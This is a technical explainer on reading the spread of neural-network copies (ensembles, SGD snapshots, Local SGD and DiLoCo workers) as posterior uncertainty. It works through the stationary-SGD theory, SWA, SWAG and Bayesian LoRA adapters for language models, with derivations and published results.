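# Estimating posterior uncertainty from the spread of model copies in training

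## Copies of a network, their spread and posterior uncertainty

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them so that the function fits a collection of examples. Almost always, many different settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well, and they can give different predictions on inputs unlike those in the training set. Bayesian statistics describes this uncertainty with a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, which is wide for weights the data leave undetermined and narrow for weights the data determine. For a network with millions or billions of weights, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, and even rough approximations take extra work after training.

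Training a network often produces several versions of its weights. Engineers may train it several times from different random starts, save snapshots during one run, or split a run among groups of machines that train separately for a while and then average their weights. Each full set of weights is a copy, and the sample covariance of the weights across copies is their spread. The spread takes little computation, but it is less clear what it measures. It may reflect how far the data leave the weights undetermined, or mostly random variation in the training procedure.

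### Loss, gradient and gradient noise

Write the weights as a vector θ with D entries and suppose there are N training examples. A loss ℓₙ(θ) measures how badly the network fits example n, and training lowers the mean loss

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓₙ(θ).

The gradient of L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves θ in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient over all N examples is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of b examples, averages their gradients into an estimate ĝ, and updates θ to θ − ηĝ, where η is the learning rate.

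A batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but each one differs from it by a random amount, called the gradient noise. If C is the covariance matrix of single-example gradients, the noise in a batch of b examples has covariance C/b. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treat this noise as Gaussian, because a batch gradient is a sum of many independent contributions, and treat C as constant in a small region around a minimum. Because of the noise, two runs that start from identical weights and draw different batches end at different weights.

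### The posterior and the Laplace approximation

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that the network with weights θ gives to the observed data. Ordinary training already contains both. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, spell out the correspondence: the usual classification loss is a negative log-probability, ℓₙ(θ) = −log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ), and weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The posterior is then

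p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) exp(−N L(θ)).

A Bayesian predicts by averaging the network's output probabilities over the posterior distribution of its weights. In practice, this means drawing some weight vectors from the posterior, running the network with each, and averaging the results. Averaging the predictions of several copies of the network takes the same steps, but it is a valid estimate of the Bayesian average only if the copies are distributed as the posterior is.

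The standard approximation to the posterior near a minimum θ* goes back to Laplace. At θ* the gradient is zero, so the first term of an expansion that changes with θ is the quadratic one:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ A (θ − θ*).

Here A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the mean loss. Its large eigenvalues correspond to sharp directions, along which the loss rises steeply, and its small ones to flat directions. With a nearly constant prior, the quadratic approximation makes the posterior proportional to exp(−½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ (N A) (θ − θ*)), which is a Gaussian with centre θ* and covariance (N A)⁻¹. A Gaussian prior of variance γ² changes the covariance to (N A + γ⁻² I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

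Suppose a model with one weight θ predicts y as θx, with observation noise of variance 1, so that the loss for one example is ½(y − θx)². The second derivative of this loss is x², and A is the mean of x² over the examples. With 100 examples whose inputs have size 2, A is 4, the posterior variance is 1/400 and the standard deviation is 0.05. If the inputs have size 0.2 instead, A falls to 0.04, the variance rises to 1/4 and the standard deviation to 0.5. Moving the weight by 0.5 from its best value then raises the total loss by only 0.5, and the posterior density drops to about 61% of its peak. With inputs of size 2, the same move raises the total loss by 50. If every input were zero, A would be zero too, and only the prior would limit the weight.

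The same example also shows why the spread is hard to interpret. At the minimum, the gradient from one data point is −x(y − θ*x), and its variance is x² times the noise variance. So C equals A here if the real noise has the variance the model assumes. Gradient noise is strongest along the sharp direction, where the posterior is narrowest. Copies that drift apart in proportion to the gradient noise would therefore differ most in the weights that the data determine best, unless curvature pulls them back strongly enough to cancel this effect.

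For real networks the Laplace formula is only a rough guide. As *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) notes, the Hessian of a network generally has some negative eigenvalues, and then its inverse is not a covariance. Practitioners usually substitute a related matrix, the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which has none. Even then, the Gaussian can put probability on weights that the true posterior makes very unlikely, and it describes only the area around one minimum when there may be many. Size is also a problem, since a network with ten million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, point out that inverting a dense covariance or sampling from it often takes time proportional to D³, where D is the number of weights. Practitioners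 therefore usually keep only the diagonal, blocks that factor into small matrices, or the part for the last layer of the network. Storing M copies of the network takes MD numbers.

### Where the copies come from

In a deep ensemble, the copies are separately trained networks. Each run has its own random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the batches, and the ensemble averages the predictions of the finished networks. An ensemble of M networks takes M full training runs, which can end near different minima.

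Snapshots are copies of a network's weights saved during a single training run. According to Mandt and colleagues, if the learning rate never decreases, SGD moves close to a minimum and then keeps moving around it, with a stationary distribution that depends on the learning rate, the batch size, the loss curvature A and the gradient noise covariance C. Saving snapshots during this late phase takes storage but almost no extra computation. The best-known method that uses them is SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the snapshots.

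The remaining source is parallel training. In the standard data-parallel scheme the machines average their gradients at every step, so that only one version of the weights exists. Local SGD lets M workers diverge for a time:

1. All workers start from the same weights.
2. Each takes τ SGD steps alone, on batches from its own share of the data.
3. The workers average their weights, and the average is the start of the next round.

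Local SGD averages the workers' weights only once every τ steps, which cuts the number of synchronizations by a factor of τ. Just before averaging, there are M copies of the model, and each worker's gap is its weights minus the average. Most analyses of Local SGD treat these gaps as an error to keep small. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) instead studies what the gaps reveal about the loss. A gap has only τ steps to grow before synchronization resets it to zero, so its size depends on the schedule as well as the data.

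DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is the form of this idea now used for language models. Between synchronizations, each worker runs AdamW, an optimizer that scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. After τ of these inner steps, each worker subtracts its current weights from its weights at the start of the round. The workers average these differences and pass the result, as if it were a gradient, to an outer optimizer, normally SGD with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates forward. All workers start the next round from the weights this outer step produces. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that if the outer optimizer were plain SGD with a learning rate of 1, the outer step would reduce to averaging the workers' weights.

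The outer momentum moves the starting point that all workers share, so it adds nothing directly to the gaps between them. The inner optimizer can add to those gaps, because DiLoCo workers keep their optimizer state from round to round, as Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) note in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Workers therefore begin each round with identical weights but different running averages. A theory of plain Local SGD, however, assumes that they begin with no differences at all.

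The experiments in *DiLoCo* (2023) trained language models of up to 400 million weights on up to 64 workers, synchronizing every 500 steps. Later work has shortened the interval and enlarged the models. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, give 100 steps as a typical interval and send the weights in fragments, one after another, to lower the peak load on the network. Charles and colleagues fixed the interval τ at 30 steps, tuned models of up to 2.4 billion weights, and used the fitted trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion. These larger models reached a lower loss on held-out text than with data-parallel training, using less than a hundredth of the communication. In April 2026 Google DeepMind reported training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per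 second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

These newer systems make a worker gap harder to define. Decoupled DiLoCo splits the weights into 24 fragments, synchronizes a different one at each step, and does not wait for slow workers. The workers never all hold the same complete set of weights at once, so anyone measuring gaps has to do it fragment by fragment and allow for workers that have taken different numbers of steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further and replaces exact synchronization with approximate synchronization, which keeps the disagreement between workers low but does not remove it.

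### The spread as a matrix

Let θ₁, …, θ_M be the copies, θ̄ their average and dₘ = θₘ − θ̄ the deviation of copy m. The spread is the sample covariance

S = (1/(M − 1)) Σₘ dₘ dₘᵀ.

For workers in Local SGD, the deviations are the worker gaps. The deviations sum to zero, so at most M − 1 of them are linearly independent. The D by D matrix S is a sum of outer products of these vectors, so its rank is also at most M − 1. The variance under S is zero along any direction perpendicular to all the deviations.

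Two copies of a network with two weights, at (1, 1) and (3, 2), have an average of (2, 1.5) and deviations of (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). Their sample covariance S has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and 1 off it. The copies agree in the direction (1, −2), so S gives it zero variance. This happens because there are only two copies, and it does not show that the data determine this combination of weights. With eight workers and nine billion weights, S is zero in all but seven directions. Any method that uses S to estimate the posterior covariance has to get the variance in the remaining directions from something else.

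One way is to keep only the variance of each weight, the diagonal of S. This takes D numbers and has no zero-variance directions unless some weight is identical in every copy. In the example, it gives the direction (1, −2) a variance of 0.8 per unit length, where the full S gives zero, because it ignores the covariance between the two weights. The estimated variances are also noisy. For M independent Gaussian copies, the standard error of each is √(2/(M − 1)) times the true value, or 82% for four copies.

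The other way is to store the M − 1 deviation vectors themselves, after which no calculation needs the D by D matrix. The variance along a unit vector v is the sum of the squared dot products v·dₘ over all M copies, divided by M − 1. The one deviation not stored is minus the sum of the others. Replacing v with the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights gives the approximate variance of a prediction. Dimlioglu and colleagues obtain the main directions of the worker gaps from the small table of dot products between stored gaps, and pool gaps from several rounds to get past the limit of M − 1 directions. Pooling works as long as the spread changes slowly from one round to the next.

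### Measuring uncertainty in predictions

Uncertainty about weights matters mostly because it affects predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that more data would remove, as opposed to randomness in the outcome. Duffield and colleagues compute it as the entropy of the copies' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two copies both give a coin toss even odds, the difference is zero. If one gives heads 99% and the other gives tails 99%, the average is again even odds, but about 0.92 bits of its 1 bit of entropy are epistemic.

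Negative log-likelihood is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a confident mistake raises it sharply. An outcome given 90% probability contributes 0.11, while one given 1% contributes 4.6. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The common version groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap over the groups. A group with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 20 points.

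*laplax* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the method of computing predictions from a distribution over weights can matter. The researchers fitted a network to noisy points on a sine curve and built a Laplace approximation from the full curvature matrix. Running the network with weights drawn from the Gaussian gave a negative log-likelihood of 3.44, while replacing the network with its linear approximation around θ* gave 0.51. The task is tiny, but it suggests one advantage of using copies from training, because training has at least visited their weights, whereas weights drawn from a Gaussian can fit badly.

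### Four views of the spread

Researchers have read the spread in four ways.

- Snapshots of one run at a well-chosen constant learning rate are approximate draws from the posterior, so their spread estimates its covariance.
- Independently trained networks settle in different minima and so cover separate modes of the posterior, which no Gaussian around a single minimum can do.
- Averages of weights along a run vary as the fitted weights would vary from one data set to another, with the sandwich covariance A⁻¹ C A⁻¹ / N, which holds even if the model is wrong.
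- Parallel workers pull apart mainly because of gradient noise and curvature, so their gaps point along sharp directions, the ones in which the posterior is narrow.

Views differ on whether the spread matches the posterior covariance in shape and scale, so that it is widest where the data are least informative. They also differ on whether copies disagree on the inputs that the network gets wrong, and on what the spread is useful for, given the computing resources each kind of copy requires.

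## The case that snapshots of one training run sample the posterior

Statisticians usually sample a posterior by designing a random process that converges to it. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), for example, adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step, scaled so that the weights follow the posterior when the steps are very small. SGD is already noisy, and Mandt and colleagues asked whether its own noise would be enough with a well-chosen learning rate. If so, snapshots from late in a run are approximate draws from the posterior, and their spread estimates the posterior covariance.

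### Where constant-rate SGD settles

The argument puts the prior into the loss. Each example's loss is −log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) − (1/N) log p(θ), so the posterior is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)). It then needs four assumptions:

1. The noise in a batch gradient is Gaussian with covariance C/b.
2. C stays about the same throughout the region where the weights move, which is plausible if a small learning rate keeps that region small.
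3. The steps are small enough that a continuous-time process is a good stand-in for the sequence of separate updates.
4. The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl, and all eigenvalues of its Hessian A are positive.

Under these assumptions SGD is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a particle on a spring that random kicks push about. With the minimum at θ = 0, the process is

dθ = −ηAθ dt + (η/√b) B dW,

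where BBᵀ = C and dW is a small Gaussian kick, independent from one instant to the next. The first term is the pull back towards the minimum and the second is the gradient noise.

The covariance Σ of the stationary distribution follows from the effect of a single step. The pull multiplies the weights by (I − ηA), and the noise adds an independent error with covariance η²C/b. After the step the covariance is therefore

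(I − ηA) Σ (I − ηA) + η²C/b = Σ − η(AΣ + ΣA) + η²AΣA + η²C/b.

Once the process has settled, a step leaves the covariance unchanged, so everything after the first Σ on the right must sum to zero. Σ is itself proportional to η, which makes η²AΣA much smaller than the other terms when η is small. Dropping it and dividing by η gives

ΣA + AΣ = (η/b) C.

With a single weight, the variance of the snapshots is Σ = ηC/(2bA). Doubling the learning rate η doubles the variance, doubling the batch size b halves it, and a more sharply curved loss (larger A) makes it smaller.

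The equation holds only for the last phase of a run. Mandt and colleagues describe an early search phase, which the theory does little to explain, followed by a second phase in which SGD moves fairly directly toward a nearby minimum. SGD begins to sample only after that, when the average gradient is small and noise dominates, so earlier snapshots record the route to the minimum.

### When the shape is right

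The posterior covariance is (NA)⁻¹, so its shape depends only on the curvature. The shape of the SGD covariance also depends on C, so whether the two shapes match depends on the noise.

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, so that C = cI for some number c, the solution is Σ = (ηc/2b) A⁻¹. This is proportional to the posterior covariance, and the right learning rate makes the two equal. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* on a quadratic loss with two weights, 20 times as curved in one direction as in the other. SGD with equal noise in every direction settled into the correct elongated Gaussian.

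Suppose instead that the model is correct and the data set is large. Then C = A, and the solution is Σ = (η/2b) I. The snapshots spread equally in all directions because stronger noise in the sharp directions exactly offsets the stronger pull toward the minimum.

The spread of the snapshots can be far from the posterior, as in a regression with two weights that combines the two cases of the earlier one-weight example. The inputs are uncorrelated, with size 2 for the first weight and 0.2 for the second. A and C are both diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.04, and the posterior variances are again 0.0025 and 0.25. But snapshots of plain SGD have the same variance for both weights at any learning rate.

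### The best learning rate

If the shape cannot be exactly right, one can still look for the scale that does least harm. Mandt and colleagues measure the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the SGD distribution to the posterior. This is the average, over SGD's weights, of the logarithm of how much more probable those weights are under SGD than under the posterior. It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows quickly when SGD visits weights that the posterior makes very unlikely. For two Gaussians with the same centre it is

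KL = ½ (N tr(AΣ) − log|NA| − log|Σ| − D),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the bars denote a determinant.

Taking the trace of both sides of the stationary equation gives tr(AΣ) = (η/2b) tr C. And since Σ is proportional to η/b, log|Σ| is D log(η/b) plus a constant. The parts of the divergence that depend on the learning rate are therefore

(ηN/4b) tr C − (D/2) log(η/b).

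Setting the derivative with respect to η/b to zero gives the best rate,

η* = 2bD / (N tr C).

Computing this rate doesn't require the Hessian, only the average gradient variance per weight, tr C/D, which takes little compute to estimate during training. At this rate, N tr(AΣ) = D, which also holds for the posterior.

In the two-weight regression with batches of one example, η* is 4/404, or about 0.0099. Both weights then have a variance of 0.00495, which is 1.98 times the posterior variance for the first weight and 0.02 times it for the second. These ratios average exactly 1, which is the most a single learning rate can achieve here. A user who treated the snapshots as posterior samples would be slightly too uncertain about the well-determined first weight and far too certain about the poorly determined second one.

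To get the shape right as well, one can replace the learning rate with a matrix H, called a preconditioner, so that the update is θ − Hĝ. The stationary equation becomes HAΣ + ΣAH = (1/b) HCH. The KL-optimal choice is

H* = (2b/N) C⁻¹.

With this choice HCH = (2b/N) H, so the right side is (2/N) H. Substituting Σ = A⁻¹/N on the left gives H/N + H/N, which is also (2/N) H. The stationary covariance therefore equals the posterior covariance exactly, whether or not C equals A. This is the strongest theoretical result for the snapshot view, since it shows that exact sampling needs only ordinary gradient noise, given the four assumptions and a full-rank C.

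But C is a D by D matrix, as large as the Hessian the method was supposed to avoid. At each step, Mandt and colleagues subtract the batch gradient from one example's gradient and add the outer product of the difference to a running average that estimates C. They consider the full preconditioner impractical for large models. The best diagonal preconditioner, with entries 2b/(N Cₖₖ), needs just D numbers, but it corrects only the scale of each weight, not the correlations between weights. The adaptive optimizers AdaGrad and RMSProp are closely related, though they came from a different line of reasoning. They divide each weight's step by the square root of its typical squared gradient, roughly √Cₖₖ, and the best overall rate for that rule is 2bD / (N Σₖ √Cₖₖ).

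### Momentum

Most training runs use momentum. In the notation of Mandt and colleagues,

v ← (1 − μ)v − ηĝ, θ ← θ + v,

where μ is the damping. The common momentum setting of 0.9 is μ = 0.1. One gradient moves the weights by η at once, by (1 − μ)η at the next step and so on, for a total of η/μ. The stationary equation turns out to be

ΣA + AΣ = (η/(μb)) C.

This is the earlier equation with η/μ in place of η, so momentum changes the scale of the spread but not its shape. At a momentum of 0.9, the variance of the snapshots is ten times what it is without momentum at the same learning rate, and the best rate is a tenth of the earlier value. The spread depends on the rate, damping and batch size only through η/(μb), so many settings of the three give the same spread.

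### One sample per pass through the data

Even if the stationary distribution is correct, snapshots that are nearly the same reveal little about its spread. Along a direction with curvature λ, the correlation between two snapshots t steps apart is exp(−ηλt), so it falls substantially only after about 1/(ηλ) steps. In the two-weight regression at the best rate, that is about 25 steps (a quarter of a pass through the data) for the first weight and about 2,500 steps (25 passes) for the second, which the data determine less well.

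Averaging the weights speeds up sampling. Let θ̂ be the average of the weights over T consecutive steps of settled SGD. For large T, its covariance is approximately A⁻¹CA⁻¹/(Tb), the sandwich covariance with N replaced by Tb, the number of examples processed. This does not depend on the learning rate or on any fixed preconditioner. If the model is correct, C = A and the covariance reduces to A⁻¹/(Tb). Averaging over one full pass through the data, T = N/b, makes it (NA)⁻¹, the posterior covariance, so each pass yields an average that behaves as an independent draw from the posterior.

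Mandt and colleagues also argue that no method with access only to stochastic gradients can produce independent posterior samples using fewer than N gradients each. If one could, averaging many of its samples would estimate the centre of the posterior more accurately than averaged SGD does with the same number of gradients. Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992 that no method using only stochastic gradients beats averaged SGD, so no such sampler exists, at least under the assumptions above. Thirty independent samples therefore require thirty passes through the data, which is less computation than thirty training runs because the model is trained from scratch only once.

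One pass is enough only if it is long compared with 1/(ηλ) for every direction. For a direction with curvature λ, the variance of the one-pass average is the posterior variance times

1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ)/x, with x = ηNλ/b.

In the two-weight regression at η = 0.0099, the factor is 0.75 for the first weight and 0.02 for the second. Raising the learning rate helps, but SGD becomes unstable at η = 2/λ for the largest λ. Here that limit is η = 0.5, and even there the second factor is only 0.57. In general, the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest has to be small compared with N/b. The alternative is again a preconditioner, but one close to A⁻¹.

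### Tests on regression

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on three data sets small enough that they could compare the results with a known posterior. They used linear regression for wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features) and protein structure (45,730 examples, 8 features), and logistic regression to tell skin pixels from other pixels in images (245,057 examples, 3 features). They ran SGD at the constant learning rate that the formula gives as best, with batch sizes of 100, 100 and 10,000 respectively. They then fitted a Gaussian to the weights along the run and computed its KL divergence from the Laplace approximation to the posterior.

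| Sampling method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 478.1 | 5.74 |

The last method fits a Gaussian to the posterior directly, by gradient descent on its mean and variances.

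The results strongly support the stationary equation. On wine and skin, the two problems with plotted covariances, the observed covariance of the weights closely matched the predicted one. The results give much weaker support to the idea that ordinary snapshots sample the posterior. With a single learning rate, the setting closest to everyday training, the divergence on the protein data was over 500 times as large as with the full preconditioner. A diagonal preconditioner hardly helped. On the skin data it did worse than a single rate, which should be impossible under the theory because a single rate is a special case of a diagonal preconditioner. Either one of the assumptions failed there or the estimate of C was poor.

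A second experiment tested the one-pass averages on 10,000 artificial examples with 10 features, drawn from the model itself so that C = A held. The spread of the averages closely resembled the posterior covariance, but the spread of single SGD iterates looked nothing like it. From random starting points, the averages captured more of the true covariance than SGLD or NUTS, a standard sampler that uses full gradients. When all three started at the posterior's peak, the averages settled fastest, but their estimate of the smallest variance was slightly biased.

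### Averaging the snapshots: SWA

Deep learning researchers used snapshots to estimate the centre of the distribution before they used them to estimate its width. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWA starts from a network that has had all or most of its usual training, for instance 75% of it. SGD then continues at a high constant learning rate, or at a rate that repeatedly falls from high to low and jumps back. With a constant rate, SWA takes one snapshot per epoch (one pass through the training data). With a cyclical rate, it takes one at the bottom of each cycle. It keeps a running average of the snapshots.

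After training, networks with batch normalization need one more pass through the data. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using stored averages of their size, and these have not been computed for the averaged weights.

The stationary distribution gives a reason to average snapshots. In many dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre, so the snapshots lie on a shell around the best weights and almost never come close to them. For a network with 10 million weights and unit variance in each direction, that distance is about 3,160 and typically varies by less than 1 between draws. The average of 100 independent draws is a tenth as far from the centre. If the loss is quadratic, a draw from the posterior has a total training loss D/2 above the minimum on average, where D is the number of weights, and the average of 100 draws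 has a hundredth of that excess.

The high learning rate makes the snapshots differ enough to be worth averaging. Conventional training lowers the rate until the noise fades and the weights settle at a single point. Izmailov and colleagues found that a constant high rate explored the region of good weights more efficiently than a cycling rate, although each snapshot performed worse on its own.

On the image benchmark CIFAR-100, SWA improved accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points over conventional training for several architectures. On the much larger ImageNet, ten extra epochs of SWA improved a standard ResNet-50 by 0.8 points. But the details do not quite fit the picture of a Gaussian around a minimum. A point nearer the minimum should have a lower training loss, yet the SWA network often had a slightly higher one than the conventionally trained network, despite its better test accuracy.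 Izmailov and colleagues explain the gain differently. In their account, conventional SGD stops near the edge of a wide flat region, beside a steep rise, and the minimum of the test loss is slightly shifted from that of the training loss. A point near the center of the region is safer under such a shift. This explanation does not require the snapshots to be posterior samples.

Later work has treated weight averaging mainly as a tool for optimization. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) lists uses in semi-supervised learning, low-precision training and meta-optimization. It also describes a newer variant, LAWA, that averages only the latest checkpoints in a rolling window. The paper suggests that averaging reduces noise and may substitute for lowering the learning rate.

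### From the average to a Gaussian: SWAG

SWA uses the mean of the snapshots and discards their spread. Maddox and colleagues kept both and called the method SWA-Gaussian, or SWAG.

1. Train the network as usual, then continue with SGD at a constant, fairly high learning rate.
2. After each epoch, update two running means: that of the weights, θ̄, and that of the squared weights.
3. Subtract the current running mean from the snapshot and store the difference as a deviation vector. Keep only the last K of these, d₁ to d_K.
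4. At the end, subtract the square of each weight's mean from the mean of its squares. This gives the variance of each weight, and these variances form the diagonal matrix Σ_diag.
5. Take as the covariance of the posterior

 Σ_SWAG = ½ (Σ_diag + (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ dₖdₖᵀ).

The factor of one half is there because both terms include each weight's variance, which would otherwise be counted twice. It also halves the measured covariance between any two weights. For the earlier pair of copies at (1, 1) and (3, 2), the SWAG formula keeps the diagonal of the sample covariance and reduces the off-diagonal entry from 1 to 0.5. The variance along (1, −2), the direction in which the copies agree, is then 0.4. This is halfway between the 0 of the full sample covariance, which allows no variance outside the few observed directions, and the 0.8 of the diagonal, which ignores those directions.

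Drawing a new set of weights never requires the full matrix. If s is the vector of standard deviations from Σ_diag, z₁ a vector of D independent standard normal numbers and z₂ a vector of K of them, then

θ̃ = θ̄ + (1/√2) s ⊙ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) Σₖ z₂ₖ dₖ

has the right covariance, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The work grows as KD. For prediction, one draws about 30 such weight vectors, runs the network with each and averages the output probabilities.

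Maddox and colleagues used K = 20 in their image experiments, so the method stores 22 numbers per weight, which can be kept outside the accelerator's memory. Training time barely changes. Most of the extra computation comes at prediction, where 30 samples require 30 runs of the network. With batch normalization, each sample also needs its own pass over some training data. On one CIFAR-100 network, about three samples were enough to match the negative log-likelihood of SWA, and about 30 gave stable accuracy.

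The remaining free choice is the learning rate, which sets the scale of the spread. Maddox and colleagues found that the assumptions behind the formula for the optimal rate, η*, do not match deep networks in practice, so they recommend choosing the rate by the negative log-likelihood on held-out validation data. The scale of SWAG's posterior is therefore partly tuned, and good calibration is only weak evidence that the raw spread had the right size.

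*TRADI* (Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues, 2019) follows the mean and variance of every weight from the random starting values to the end of training. It uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a predicted value with a noisy observation at each step, and then samples about 20 networks. To predict each weight's variance, the filter adds η² times the variance of the gradient, with no term for curvature, so the estimate would keep growing without the correction from the observed weights. In the stationary equation, curvature keeps the spread finite.

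### What the 2019 experiments found

The most direct evidence that SWAG captures the posterior's shape comes from measuring the loss along SWAG's main directions of variance. Maddox and colleagues computed the main eigenvectors of the SWAG covariance for PreResNet-164, a 164-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-100. They then moved the weights away from the SWA average along each eigenvector and recorded the regularized training loss, which is the negative log posterior up to scale and a constant. The loss rose more slowly in directions where SWAG had larger variance. In the plane of the first and second eigenvectors, and in that of the third and fourth, the loss contours lined up with the SWAG Gaussian. The results were similar for another residual network and for VGG-16.

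This supports the view, since the procedure did not measure the loss surface directly. But the evidence covers at most 20 of more than a million directions, and the training run determined which ones. Maddox and colleagues expected SWAG to underestimate the variance along random directions, because the snapshots occupy a low-dimensional subspace and a random direction lies almost entirely outside it.

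The second kind of evidence is prediction quality. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on the CIFAR-100 test images for the same architecture.

| Method | Training runs | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional SGD | 1 | 0.9465 |
| Laplace approximation, Kronecker factors | 1 | 0.7881 |
| SWA | 1 | 0.7370 |
| Ensemble of conventional networks | 3 | 0.6922 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 1 | 0.6770 |
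| SWAG | 1 | 0.6595 |
| Ensemble of conventional networks | 5 | 0.6478 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 3 | 0.6178 |

A single SWAG run did better than three independently trained networks and nearly as well as five. The ensemble of three was more accurate (82.1% against 79.9%), so SWAG's advantage came from better-calibrated confidence. Three SWAG runs together did better than everything else, so using different starting points added something that the spread of one run lacked.

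On CIFAR-100, most of this improvement did not depend on the shape of the spread. Moving from conventional SGD to SWA, which changes only the centre, lowers the figure by 0.21, and adding the Gaussian lowers it by a further 0.08. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number chosen on validation data, achieves three quarters of that 0.08 without any distribution over weights.

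The spread helped more when the test images came from a different source. When the same architecture was trained on the ten-class set CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, which has similar classes but different pictures, its negative log-likelihood was 1.22 with temperature scaling and 0.97 with SWAG. Sampled networks can disagree about unfamiliar images that deserve less confidence, but temperature scaling cannot identify those images because it applies one number, fitted to familiar images, to every prediction. The gain was smaller on text. On the Penn Treebank corpus, an older recurrent language model had a test perplexity (the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per word) of 56.7 with SWA and 56.26 with SWAG.

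One result counts against the claim that the snapshots themselves are posterior samples. If they were, averaging their predictions should work about as well as averaging the predictions of samples from a Gaussian fitted to them. Averaging the snapshots' predictions did slightly better on VGG-16 (0.898 against 0.948, where lower is better) but much worse on PreResNet-164 (0.784 against 0.660) and on a wide residual network (0.766 against 0.608).

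### Adapters for language models

Storing 22 numbers per weight is a serious burden for a language model with billions of weights, so recent uses of SWAG restrict it to a small part of the model, usually an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a pretrained weight matrix W₀ stays frozen and fine-tuning learns a correction UV, where U is n by r, V is r by m and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the correction has about 65,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The spread across snapshots then describes only uncertainty about the adapter, given the frozen model.

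Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, applied SWAG to adapters of rank 8 on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and sampled 15 sets of adapter weights. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school science. They also combined five SWAG runs, a variant called MultiSWAG. The negative log-likelihoods were:

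| Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned adapter | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| SWA | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| SWAG | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| MultiSWAG, five runs | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

On OpenBookQA, SWA raised accuracy from 77.9% to 81.2% but made the model much more overconfident and increased its negative log-likelihood by almost half. Sampling from the Gaussian around the same average removed the overconfidence with no loss of accuracy. SWA and SWAG share the same centre, so the difference between their results is due to the spread. That difference is larger than any in the 2019 CIFAR-100 figures. A single SWAG run still did worse than the plain adapter on CommonsenseQA. It was also worse on all four tests that used questions from data sets it wasn't trained on, including ARC-Challenge (1.28 against 1.15).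 An ensemble of five plain adapters scored about the same as one on most of these tasks, which surprised Onal and colleagues.

Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) reduce the space further in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*. They write the correction as PRQ, where P and Q come from the largest singular components of the pretrained matrix and stay frozen. Only the r by r core R is trained, and SWAG estimates its covariance alone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. A plain LoRA adapter of rank 8 had a negative log-likelihood of 0.933. SWAG on that adapter lowered it to 0.351 and stored 9.4 million numbers. SWAG on a core of rank 25, with five deviation vectors, reached 0.360 and stored about 0.4 million. Accuracy was close to 87% in all three cases.

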